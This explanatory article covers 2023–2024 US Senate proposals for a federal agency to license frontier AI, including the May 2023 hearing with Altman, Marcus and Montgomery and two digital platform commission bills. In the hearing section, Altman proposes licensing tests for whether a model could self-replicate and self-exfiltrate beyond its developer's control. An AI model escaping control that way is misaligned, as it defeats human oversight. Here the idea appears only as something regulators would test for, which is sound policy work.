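# US Senate proposals for a federal licensing agency over frontier AI, 2023–2024

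## What a federal license is and how the Senate could create one

Between May 2023 and December 2024, US senators proposed several plans for a federal body to license, register or review the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency. Two bills, one introduced two days later and the other in July, would each have created a commission for digital platforms. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline of a licensing law. The Senate's leadership worked on lighter rules, and a group around Senator Mitt Romney spent much of 2024 on a plan limited to extreme risks.

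None of these proposals became law, although in October 2023 the law firm Covington, in *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy*, thought it likely that at least some targeted AI legislation could pass in the near future. The idea of a license has since come back. By December 4, 2026, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

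### Registration, review, license and liability

A license is a government body's permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. The body can refuse the license or withdraw it. A company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a nuclear power plant in the United States, and the Commission can suspend or revoke the license if the company breaks its terms. Most licenses cover more ordinary activities, and Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023) gives driving, hunting, fishing and starting a business as examples. A driver's license belongs to a person and a nuclear license to an operator and its plant, so anyone who proposes to license AI has to say whether the license belongs to the company or to each model. Speakers at the May 2023 hearing mostly discussed licensing models. The law firm Pillsbury summarized the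 idea as an agency that would license each AI program that met its safety requirements and could revoke the license after a violation.

Pre-deployment review is the testing or examination of a product, by or for the government, before its release. For example, reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) study a manufacturer's clinical trials before a new drug goes on sale. American drug law ties this review to a license, because selling a new drug without the FDA's approval is illegal. Review can also exist without a license. A government laboratory could test an AI model and report its findings without having the power to block the model's release.

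Registration is a lighter requirement than licensing. A company must give a government body information about itself or its product, but it does not need the body's approval. Something similar existed for AI models for just over a year. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies developing certain powerful models to tell the government about their training, their testing and the ownership of their data. A company could go ahead once it had filed its report. The requirement ended when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress.

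Liability applies after someone is harmed. A driver hurt by defective brakes can sue the carmaker, even though no regulator had to approve the brakes before the car went on sale. The prospect of paying damages is supposed to make the manufacturer careful. Much of this law is state law, but Congress can add to it by passing a statute with a private right of action, which lets injured people sue without waiting for a government agency.

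Congress can also remove liability, as it did for online services in 1996. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from most liability for content that other people supply. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network. In 2023 nobody had settled whether this protection covered chatbots, which compose their own answers. The question still figured in the licensing debate, because several senators at the May hearing regarded Section 230 as a mistake that Congress had made with social media and should not repeat.

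Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It can matter to companies as much as the federal rules do, because a firm that sells nationwide would otherwise have to follow whatever each state enacts. At least 48 states had taken up more than 1,000 bills mentioning AI in their 2025 sessions by late April, according to a count cited by the Congressional Research Service. A federal bill can leave state laws in place, override them permanently or suspend them temporarily. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a temporary preemption plan from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte.

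### Four questions for each proposal

Whatever a plan is called, its effect depends on which companies it covers, which harms the agency may consider, what powers the agency has, and where it sits in government. The first three, as set by law, make up the agency's mandate.

The 2023–2024 proposals differed most visibly over whom they covered. Some covered large online platforms of every kind. Others covered frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. People can adapt a general-purpose model to many different tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering medical questions. Because the highest capability keeps rising, each frontier proposal had to define which models counted, and drafters could choose between two kinds of rule.

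A compute threshold covers a model if its training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. In training, computers adjust a model's internal numbers to fit enormous quantities of data, and the number of additions and multiplications this takes is a rough measure of the size of the effort. Biden's order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. That was reportedly more than any model then in use had needed, though by May 2025 one model, Grok-3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, had passed it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth as many.

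A capability threshold covers a model if it can do specified dangerous things, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. Altman presented both compute and capability thresholds to senators in May 2023 and, by Pillsbury's account, argued that a capability threshold would be more effective. The choice also affects when a company can tell whether its model is covered. A company can estimate its compute before training begins, but it usually learns what a model can do by testing it after training. Experts disagree about how well either kind of threshold identifies dangerous models.

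A licensing agency could be responsible for many kinds of harm or only a few. Senators at the May hearing worried about disinformation, biased decisions, invasions of privacy and lost jobs, and an agency responsible for all of these would have a say over most uses of AI. California's S.B. 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, focused on critical harms such as those from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An agency with a similarly short list would be smaller and face less opposition, but it would leave most of the senators' concerns to others.

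A federal AI agency might have the power to refuse or revoke a license, fine a company, order it to change a product, or only collect reports. Refusing a license is stronger than a fine because it keeps the product off the market. A rich company can budget for a fine, even one on the scale of the EU AI Act, whose penalties rise to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Licensing also requires the company to persuade the agency before release, whereas an agency that can only sue has to gather its evidence while the model is already in use.

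The last question is where to put the licensing body. The usual options are a new independent commission, a new office inside an existing department, or more authority for existing agencies. Brookings favored a new agency, noting that the spread of the car led to a federal highway safety agency and that radio and television led to the Federal Communications Commission. It argued that the alternative was a "Tower of Babel" of separate AI rules for finance, health, transportation, education, housing and employment. The argument for using existing agencies is that their staff already know their fields. A bank examiner, for example, knows what a bad loan decision looks like, whether a person or a program made it.

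### Who could act in early 2023

The United States had only sector agencies to regulate AI. On April 25, 2023, three weeks before Altman testified, four agencies jointly pledged to enforce their existing laws against harms from automated systems. The four were the Civil Rights Division of the Justice Department, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers. A lender whose software discriminated against Black applicants broke the same law as one whose loan officers did, and the FTC could bring a case against a company that lied about what its AI could do, as it could against any other false advertiser.

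These laws applied to particular uses of a system, such as lending, hiring or advertising. They seldom applied to training a general-purpose model or releasing it to the public. No federal law specifically governed such models, and no agency could require a developer to have one tested or to seek permission before releasing it.

Congress had already passed laws on AI, but none dealt with licensing. *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report from August of that year, reviews them. The most expansive, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, organized federal research and set up an office and an advisory committee. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which was published in January 2023. Other acts set rules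 for how federal agencies buy AI, list their own uses of it and train their staff. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which did not pass, would have gone further by having the FTC require certain companies to assess the effects of automated decisions about people.

The sector agencies had also prepared little. In November 2020 the White House budget office told them to report which of their legal powers might apply to AI and what rules they were considering. Harris found that, nearly three years later, few appeared to have published a comprehensive answer.

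### From a hearing to a law

Senators can take up an idea in a hearing, a framework or a bill, which are easy to confuse in news reports. At a hearing, a committee or subcommittee questions witnesses in public. This can quickly make an idea respectable, but it does not change the law. A framework is a published outline of what a law should contain. It has no legal text or formal standing in Congress, so senators cannot vote on it or amend it. A bill is legal text that a member formally introduces, and only a bill can become law. Several of the best-known licensing plans of 2023 and 2024 existed mostly or only as frameworks.

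Under Senate rules, a new bill normally goes to the one committee with jurisdiction over the subject that "predominates" in the text, which usually means the subject that takes up the most space. *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (Oleszek 2021) gives the example that a bill mainly about private and state forests goes to the Agriculture Committee, while one mainly about federal forests goes to Energy and Natural Resources, even if each bill also covers the other kind of forest. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes most of these decisions. A bill can be sent to two committees, but this rarely happens.

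The Senate's Commerce and Judiciary committees were rivals for jurisdiction over AI. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* assigns Commerce communications, interstate commerce, the regulation of consumer products and services, technology policy, and standards. It assigns Judiciary civil liberties, the courts, and the protection of trade against monopolies. AI is on neither list, and a drafter could write a bill to favor referral to either committee, as two 2023 bills to create a federal commission regulating digital platforms show. Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch framed the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* as platform oversight, and it went to Commerce. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham wrote the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* as an amendment to the Clayton Act, one of the main antitrust statutes, and it went to Judiciary, according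 to LegiScan.

A Senate committee can hold hearings on a subject even if bills about it go to another committee. Altman testified before a Judiciary subcommittee, but that gave Judiciary no claim on a licensing bill if the parliamentarian judged the text to be mainly about technology or commerce. Rivalry between the committees became one of the obstacles to a law.

Most bills die in committee. If the committee does report a bill to the full Senate, the majority leader decides whether to bring it up. Senators may debate almost any bill without limit, and ending debate requires a cloture vote, which normally needs 60 of the 100 senators. The Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2026) describes how opponents can hold up the motion to begin work on a bill and then the bill itself, so supporters may need 60 votes twice. Each time, they typically wait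 two days for the vote, and up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow. Leaders with a crowded calendar therefore prefer bills that already have support in both parties. In the Congress of 2023–2024, Democrats and their independent allies held 51 seats, so a contested licensing bill needed at least nine Republican votes. It also had to pass the Republican-controlled House.

The Senate can bypass these steps and pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent, without a vote, if no senator objects. Party staff first circulate the bill by email to check for objections. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection recently blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, while two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed.

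Senators can also add a provision to a larger bill that Congress is bound to pass. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those laws were AI provisions in spending bills or in the annual defense authorization act.

All of this has to happen within a two-year Congress. When a Congress ends, every bill that has not passed both chambers dies, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next one. Bennet first introduced his platform commission bill in 2022, and after it died with that Congress, he reintroduced it with Welch in May 2023. All the plans of 2023 and 2024 appeared in the 118th Congress, which ended on January 3, 2025. The Romney group introduced its bill in December 2024, only weeks before the end.

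## The hearing of May 16, 2023, where OpenAI asked for a licensing agency

Altman testified before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Hawley, of Missouri, was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened by playing a recording of an AI-generated imitation of his voice, warning about technology that outpaces regulation. Software trained on his floor speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had written the words. He then said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now faced the same choice on AI.

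Thirteen senators spoke over almost three hours, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Each had seven minutes in the main round, so nearly all discussion of licensing came in short, often interrupted exchanges. Altman testified alongside Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Altman and Marcus favored a new federal agency. Montgomery opposed one, though her answers wavered. Senator Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to plead for regulation.

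### Altman's plan

In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing AI models above a threshold of capabilities. This wording allowed for registration alone, so it left open whether the government could block a model. In his shorter oral statement, he dropped registration and spoke of "licensing and testing requirements." He also suggested in the written statement that officials bring together experts from many organizations to write the safety standards and update them regularly.

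Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked Altman whether an agency should be able to take away a company's license and so put it out of business. Altman replied that it clearly should have that power, but he had abandoned this position by 2025.

Sam Altman gave the fullest version of the plan in reply to Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that Congress might still rush to regulate the technology and damage it, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use it to kill everyone. He then asked each witness for two or three rules they would make as king or queen for a day.

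Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities," enforce safety standards, and be able to revoke licenses. The standards would focus on dangerous capabilities, and a model would have to pass specific tests before release. His example was a test of whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild," which means copying itself onto computers outside its developer's control. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency, who could say whether the model met the stated thresholds.

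The plan depended heavily on the tests, because without an agreed list the agency would have no clear basis for refusing a license and the auditors would have nothing to check. Kennedy asked Altman to send him the tests, and Altman promised he would. Kennedy also asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said that he loved his current job and offered to recommend qualified people.

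The timing of the license was less clear. Altman's written statement covered both developing and releasing models, and a company would need a license to develop a model before training it. When Hawley asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, Altman rejected the pause and said the important thing was audits and safety standards that a model had to pass before training. But a model's capabilities can't be tested until it is trained, so an agency deciding whether to allow a training run would have to judge from the planned amount of computing or from tests on earlier models. Altman did not say which he meant.

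### Which models would need a license

Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any law would need a section defining what it regulated, and asked Altman to "take a stab at it." Altman wanted strict licensing for some systems and much lighter treatment for smaller companies, small-scale researchers, and open-source models, which developers publish for others to download and modify. He thought these might still need some rules but did not want to slow them down.

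Altman told Ossoff that the easiest way to decide which models needed a license was by the amount of compute used to train them. The threshold would have to change over time, and it might have to fall, because developers keep finding more efficient algorithms. As models need less compute to reach the same capability, a fixed threshold would gradually exempt more capable models. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, which he considered harder to write but more accurate.

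Ossoff asked which capabilities should require a license. Altman said he would rather send a considered answer later, but Ossoff reminded him that he was giving an opinion, not making law. Altman then suggested the ability to persuade, manipulate, or otherwise influence people's behavior or beliefs, and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

A licensing rule about biological agents might have covered few models or none in 2023, while one about influencing people's beliefs could have covered a great many. Altman had told Hawley earlier that morning that the ability of current models to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, and Marcus had cited an unpublished experiment in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. Taken literally, Altman's persuasion threshold might well have covered ChatGPT, along with some of the smaller and open-source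 models he wanted to exempt.

It also fit poorly with what he had just told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat. Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme that could regulate "the vastness of this game-changing tool," and mentioned a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest that had spread widely online. Altman suggested that the law require labels on generated images. Hirono replied that this did not require an entire licensing scheme, and Altman agreed. He explained that he wanted the license for the approach to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, not for what models could do in 2023. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He was not sure how long it would take to get there.

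This answer meant that Altman's proposed license would not have dealt with most of what the senators had come to discuss. They had asked about cloned voices, false information on where to vote, songs in the style of Garth Brooks, local newspapers losing their income, and jobs. Altman favored some regulation of several of these, including disclosure rules for AI-generated content, but separately from the license. A senator who supported "licensing" to stop election fraud in 2024 could therefore want a different agency from an executive who supported it for systems that did not yet exist.

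Ossoff also asked whether a law should forbid a model from having a dangerous capability or only forbid people from using that capability. Altman said there should be limits on both what a released model can do and what it actually does.

### Marcus's safety case

Durbin asked which existing agency could handle AI. Marcus answered that many could respond in some ways, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, but that the country probably needed a new "Cabinet-level organization" that worked on AI full-time. He said that there were many risks, that there was too much information for part-time regulators to follow, and that someone had to supply technical expertise and coordinate the other agencies' work.

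Marcus modeled the agency's work on that of the Food and Drug Administration. Before wide release, a company would have to submit a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a product is safe enough to use. Marcus also wanted the company to explain why the benefits outweighed the harms. Scientists from outside the company would decide whether the case had dealt with enough of the risks. Marcus told Kennedy that the agency should keep monitoring products after release and have the authority to recall them.

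Marcus wanted outside review to depend on how many people a product would reach. He said a company might release something to a million or ten million people and discover problems early, but that nobody should put a system in front of 100 million people without outside review. Counting users is easier than measuring a capability, as Altman's approach required. Marcus's main example was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let AI systems access source code and the internet. He said it frightened him, and he wanted an outside agency to check such a product for cybersecurity problems before release. But a program like that can be dangerous with far fewer than 100 million users, so a user threshold could miss it.

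Marcus gave more detail on his proposal in his written answers of June 13, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023). Small research releases would need only something like simple registration. For large ones, outside experts could demand more data and further safeguards, as reviewers do for a new medicine. The new agency would coordinate existing agencies and look for gaps in the law. Marcus also recommended "licensing and watermarking" every generative AI system in public use, so that investigators could trace harm to its source. Such a license would serve more to identify systems than to approve them, and it would apply to far more products than the license Altman proposed.

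Marcus and Altman both also wanted some form of international regulation. Marcus argued that it would benefit companies too, because training a separate model for each of some 190 countries would be wasteful. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and thought the United States could set standards for other countries, partly because of its power over the companies and the supply of advanced chips. Durbin hoped Congress would create an American agency, but said it would have no jurisdiction over AI from abroad. On May 22, according to Pillsbury, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict the release of the most powerful ones.

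### IBM's case against a new agency

*Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023) compared AI to a wrench, which can be used to assemble a desk or an airplane, products with different rules that depend mainly on what is being made. IBM wanted Congress to regulate AI in the same way, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, which it called "precision regulation." Montgomery wrote that focusing on generative AI as a technology would be "a serious error." Under IBM's proposal, a chatbot that recommends restaurants would face few requirements, while a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job would face more, including bias tests and an assessment of its possible effects on the public.

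Graham asked IBM's Christina Montgomery whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology. "I don't think so," she said, and began to explain that existing regulators could handle many of the issues. Graham interrupted to say that IBM did not think the country needed an agency. When he asked whether these tools should require a license, she answered that some of them potentially should. Graham said he did not understand how anyone could call a technology transformative and oppose an agency for it.

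Montgomery conceded more as the morning went on. She told Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that existing regulators had been clear about their ability to act in their own fields, a claim partly supported by a joint pledge four agencies had made in April. But when Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, Montgomery agreed.

Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, then noted that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked whether Montgomery could imagine a need for a nimble agency to do something similar for AI. "Oh, absolutely. Yes," she answered. When Booker asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency, she was more careful. She said Congress should make sure it had the skills and resources to impose requirements on uses of the technology and to understand emerging risks, "so, yes."

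About a week after the concession, Montgomery opposed a new agency outright in *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, an opinion article in The Hill. She argued that it would take years to create and would know nothing about the industries where people use AI. The Federal Railroad Administration understands railroads, for example, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already regulates cars and could take on self-driving ones. She proposed making "every agency an AI agency," with more money for expertise and a central office of specialists that would advise regulators but not regulate.

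Montgomery also changed her answer on lawsuits. At the hearing, Blumenthal suggested that the standard of care she favored for companies would fit with a private right of action, and she said that was exactly right. In her written answers of June 5, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she wanted expert agencies rather than private plaintiffs to enforce the rules, and federal law to override state laws on similar matters. The written answers are probably a better guide to IBM's position than her quick reply at the hearing.

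Hirono saw a weakness in IBM's proposal to regulate AI by use. She told Montgomery that the same tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, and that she did not see how a rule about uses would distinguish the two. IBM's approach works best where a business chooses a system for a known purpose, such as screening loan applications. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot because its developer does not know what each user will ask for.

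### The senators' views of an agency

Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Booker and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, as supporters of a federal AI agency. *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, published in the magazine Reason the same day, reported that senators and witnesses had "widely endorsed" a new regulator, and called this a terrible idea. The transcript shows more doubt among the senators than Reason's account suggests, including from the two who led the subcommittee.

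Graham was the most direct advocate of a license. He described three established ways of protecting people from a dangerous product: statutes, lawsuits and agencies. In his view, no statute covered AI, and social media had shown what happens when people cannot sue. He described a mother who complained three times that bullies were using an app to torment her child and got no response. The child committed suicide, and the law left the mother unable to sue the company. He compared an AI agency to nuclear regulation, under which nobody can simply decide to build a reactor. He wanted the agency to be "more nimble and smarter than Congress" and thought the threat of losing a license would make companies careful.

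Welch reached the same conclusion from his experience in both chambers. Congress could not keep up with the speed of technology, he said, so "we absolutely have to have an agency." He pointed to the commissions that Congress had created when railroads were exploiting farmers and when Wall Street had no rules. His agency would be much broader than anything Altman had requested. It would cover social media as well as AI, like the one in the platform commission bill that he and Senator Michael Bennet reintroduced two days later.

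Welch also asked each witness what could go wrong with an agency. Altman feared that regulation might slow American companies and let China move ahead, or burden small firms with requirements that only a company like OpenAI could meet. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the companies it is supposed to regulate. He described an agency that only appeared to act while its paperwork kept smaller competitors out. Montgomery worried that debate over an agency would distract from holding companies responsible for harm they were already causing.

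Booker was sympathetic to an agency but worried about a handful of rich companies controlling the technology. Altman conceded that only a small number of firms would be able to train the most advanced models. He said this had dangers but also benefits, because fewer firms would be easier to watch closely. It would also suit the firms already in the lead, and Marcus told Booker he was scared of such concentration.

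Blumenthal, a former federal prosecutor who had also spent twenty years as Connecticut's attorney general, did not object to an agency in principle but worried about enforcement. He warned the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them." He counted the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, among others, as agencies with more failures than successes. Coons had made a similar point about existing regulators, so a shortage of money and staff counted against both IBM's approach and Altman's. Putting AI under the FTC would not help if the FTC could not hire people who understood the models, and a new commission would face the same problem while starting with no staff.

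Hawley doubted that agencies would stay independent even with enough money. He said they usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch, and that this had been the country's history for a hundred years. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked the witnesses. He said Congress could create a broad private right of action and allow class actions, so that anyone harmed by medical or election misinformation from an AI system could bring evidence to court.

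Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't already sue OpenAI. Hawley answered that no federal right guaranteed them the ability to sue over harm from generative AI. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits as one tool but doubted they would be enough. He said they would make many lawyers wealthy and could take a decade or more. He also said existing law had gaps. For example, it was not designed for a foreign government that produced billions of pieces of misinformation, each too minor to sue over. Hawley thought the threat of litigation worked faster than litigation itself, and asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion suit.

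The disagreement was partly about which harms to worry about. To win a lawsuit, a victim must show an injury and connect it to a product. Lawsuits therefore suit Hawley's examples of bad medical advice much better than Altman's concerns, since nobody could sue effectively after a model had helped start an epidemic. Hawley did not rule out an agency. He said that perhaps this one would be different, and by September he had joined Blumenthal in proposing both licenses and a right to sue.

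### What remained undefined

By the end of the hearing, all three witnesses had accepted Blumenthal's basic principles for a law: transparency, accountability and limits on use. They had also agreed with Graham that AI companies should not get the immunity that Section 230 gave social media. Senators from both parties had openly supported a licensing agency, as had Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of the details had to wait for the written answers that senators requested afterward.

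Kennedy asked Altman for a specific list of tests that a model had to pass before release. In his reply of June 22, *Questions for the Record* (2023), Altman instead described OpenAI's own process. A safety board reviewed models that were likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. The company "sometimes" set numerical targets, such as the percentage of requests in a risky category that a model should refuse, and at other times judged more broadly whether its understanding of the risks was stable enough. Altman enclosed a report on the testing of GPT-4 but gave no list of pass marks that an agency could adopt. He wrote that OpenAI and other laboratories were still working on standardized tests for dangerous capabilities.

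This was a serious gap, because the license Altman had described to Kennedy depended on such tests. An agency could have started by relying on expert judgment, as OpenAI did, but a company that lost its license on that basis would have had good reason to challenge the decision as arbitrary. Companies could also have more easily persuaded officials who had no fixed standard to apply.

The same letter listed among the "many open questions" how to define the most capable models and how to protect smaller firms from unnecessary burdens. Altman now supported combining registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of models more capable than those already shown to be safe. He suggested that license holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt strong security, which sounds like a license for a company. The discussion at the hearing had mostly been about licensing models,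 and nobody had asked whether the license should apply to the company or the model.

Plans for the agency itself were just as vague. Marcus wrote to the senators that he was no expert on how to structure one, and suggested starting with the FDA's organization chart, perhaps with separate directors for chatbots and driverless cars or for different risks such as cybercrime. Nobody at the hearing had proposed a budget or a staff size. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had also raised an obstacle inside the Senate, saying that the Commerce and Judiciary committees would have to decide how to move forward on the privacy law she wanted as a foundation for AI rules.

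## Two bills for a digital platform commission, May and July 2023

On May 18, 2023, two days after Altman testified, Welch and Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act, S. 1671. On July 27, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, S. 2597. Both bills had full legal text, unlike the witnesses' proposals at the hearing, but only the Warren–Graham bill included a licensing requirement.

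Bennet first proposed his digital platform commission in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Welch, then a member of the House, introduced a version there, as MeriTalk reported. They designed it for social networks, search engines and online stores. After the Altman hearing, the Bennet–Welch bill also looked like a way to regulate AI, and Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023) reported that the idea had gained momentum.

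According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), the sponsors revised the bill to make clear that an "algorithmic process" included one that generates content or makes decisions. They also added audits and public assessments of the risks from algorithms. In the bill's opening findings, they warned that generative AI could magnify harms that platforms already caused, such as the spread of disinformation, addiction among minors and the collapse of local newspapers.

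### The Bennet–Welch commission

Under S. 1671, the President would appoint five commissioners, with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms. No more than three could belong to the same party, and none could own shares in the companies they regulated. The commission would prioritize hiring people with backgrounds in fields such as computer science and data science, and its research office would have at least 20 staff. It could also train unpaid engineers to watch for violations.

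Blumenthal had warned in May that a new agency without money and experts would be useless. The bill would have authorized $100 million for 2023, rising in steps to $500 million a year from 2027 through 2032, or about $4 billion over ten years. The Federal Trade Commission's entire budget in 2023 was roughly $430 million. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money the bill authorized.

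The plan included an 18-member Code Council to draft codes of conduct and technical standards, including some on algorithmic transparency. Six seats would go to platforms and their trade associations, six to public interest groups and academics, and six to technical experts. At least three of the platform seats would go to the largest companies. Once the commission asked for a code, the council would have 180 to 360 days to vote on a proposal. The commission would then take public comments for 45 to 90 days, decide whether to adopt, change or reject the proposal, and write a formal rule.

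This arrangement would have given a new agency access to expertise that it could not quickly hire. It would also have given the regulated companies a third of the seats on the council where rules began, which is close to the capture Marcus and Hawley feared. The bill limited this danger by giving the council no power to issue rules and letting the commission write rules without it. Speed was a harder problem, because a code could take 15 months to reach the start of formal rulemaking and developers were releasing new frontier models faster than that.

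The strictest rules would apply to "systemically important" platforms. To qualify, a platform had to meet four conditions:

- It was open to the public on one side.
- It had significant engagement among its users, for example through groups or shared posts.
- It did business mainly across state or national borders.
- Its operations had significant nationwide economic, social or political effects.

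The commission would define the last condition by rule. It could consider a platform's market power, its number of daily users, its influence over the news, and the harm to people if the platform excluded them.

Within 180 days of the Senate confirming three commissioners, the commission had to decide *whether* to write rules on audits, risk assessments and letting users move their data between services. Akin Gump described the audits and risk assessments as requirements, but the bill required only this decision. The commission did have to issue a design code to protect children by the same deadline.

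A platform that knowingly broke the law could owe up to 15 percent of its worldwide revenue each year, more than twice the top rate in the EU's AI Act. The commission could order a company to stop a practice or to compensate victims. Anyone who claimed to have suffered damage could complain to the commission or sue in federal court, which was much of what Hawley had asked for at the hearing. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. The commission would also advise on mergers involving systemically important platforms. The FTC and the Justice Department could use its advice to reject a merger that broke no antitrust law but conflicted with the commission's purposes.

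The commission in S. 1671 could not, however, require a company to get permission before operating. The bill created no licenses, although the word "licensee" appears in its published text, in a clause on who receives copies of investigation reports. The word seems to be left over from an almost identical clause in the Communications Act of 1934, the law that created the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters.

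### OpenAI under the Bennet–Welch bill

The day the bill came out, Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023) described it as a plan to oversee both digital platforms and AI providers. The Milken Institute, a think tank, later wrote that the bill specifically targeted AI. Under the bill's definitions, however, a company that only trained a frontier model and sold it to others would probably have escaped most, and perhaps all, of the bill's duties.

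S. 1671 defined a "digital platform" as an online service that acts as an intermediary, facilitating interactions between users "and" interactions between users and either outside sellers or the service itself. The definition expressly included services that offer users "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes," as ChatGPT did in May 2023. But ChatGPT's users interacted with the model, not with each other, so on a literal reading of "and," it was not a digital platform.

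A court might have rejected the literal reading because it would also have excluded Google's search engine, which does not connect its users with each other either. The sponsors almost certainly meant to include search engines, since the bill's definition of an algorithmic process mentions displaying search results to a platform's user. If either kind of interaction was enough, the bill covered ChatGPT.

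OpenAI's other main product, its application programming interface (API), fit the bill's definition less well. The company sold other businesses access to the API, which let their software send requests to OpenAI's models over the internet. The API might have qualified as an online service, because the bill counted a "back-end online-support system" as one. But the customer dealt with the public, and so looked more like the intermediary. A laboratory that delivered a model for customers to run on their own computers, or that trained a model and kept it in-house, would not have been offering an online service.

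Even if the bill did cover ChatGPT, it would have placed few specific duties on OpenAI. The commission could have demanded information from the company and written general rules for chatbots, and users could have sued over violations. But ChatGPT could not have been systemically important because its users did not engage significantly with one another, so the audit and risk-assessment rules could have applied to the software that ranks posts on Facebook but not to GPT-4. OpenAI might even have avoided the general rules as a "small digital platform business," a term the bill left the Small Business Administration to define. The company had only a few hundred employees in early 2023.

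The harms in the commission's mandate also differed from those Altman had described. Its seven purposes included competition, access to government services, a diversity of views, and algorithms that are "fair, transparent, and safe." The commission could perhaps have used the word "safe" to justify a rule about biological weapons, but the bill did not mention dangerous capabilities or require anyone to test a model before releasing it.

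### The Warren–Graham license

S. 2597 would amend the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, by labeling its existing text "division A" and adding a "division B" of eight titles. Division B would create a Digital Consumer Protection Commission and give it new laws to enforce on transparency, competition, privacy and national security.

*Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023) summarizes the bill's main provisions. Dominant platforms could no longer favor their own products over those of rivals, and a company like Amazon could not both own a marketplace and compete in it. The commission could review both proposed and completed mergers. Platforms would have to publish their rules on removing content and let users appeal. On national security, a dominant platform would need American owners or an American subsidiary, and platforms would have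 to identify bots.

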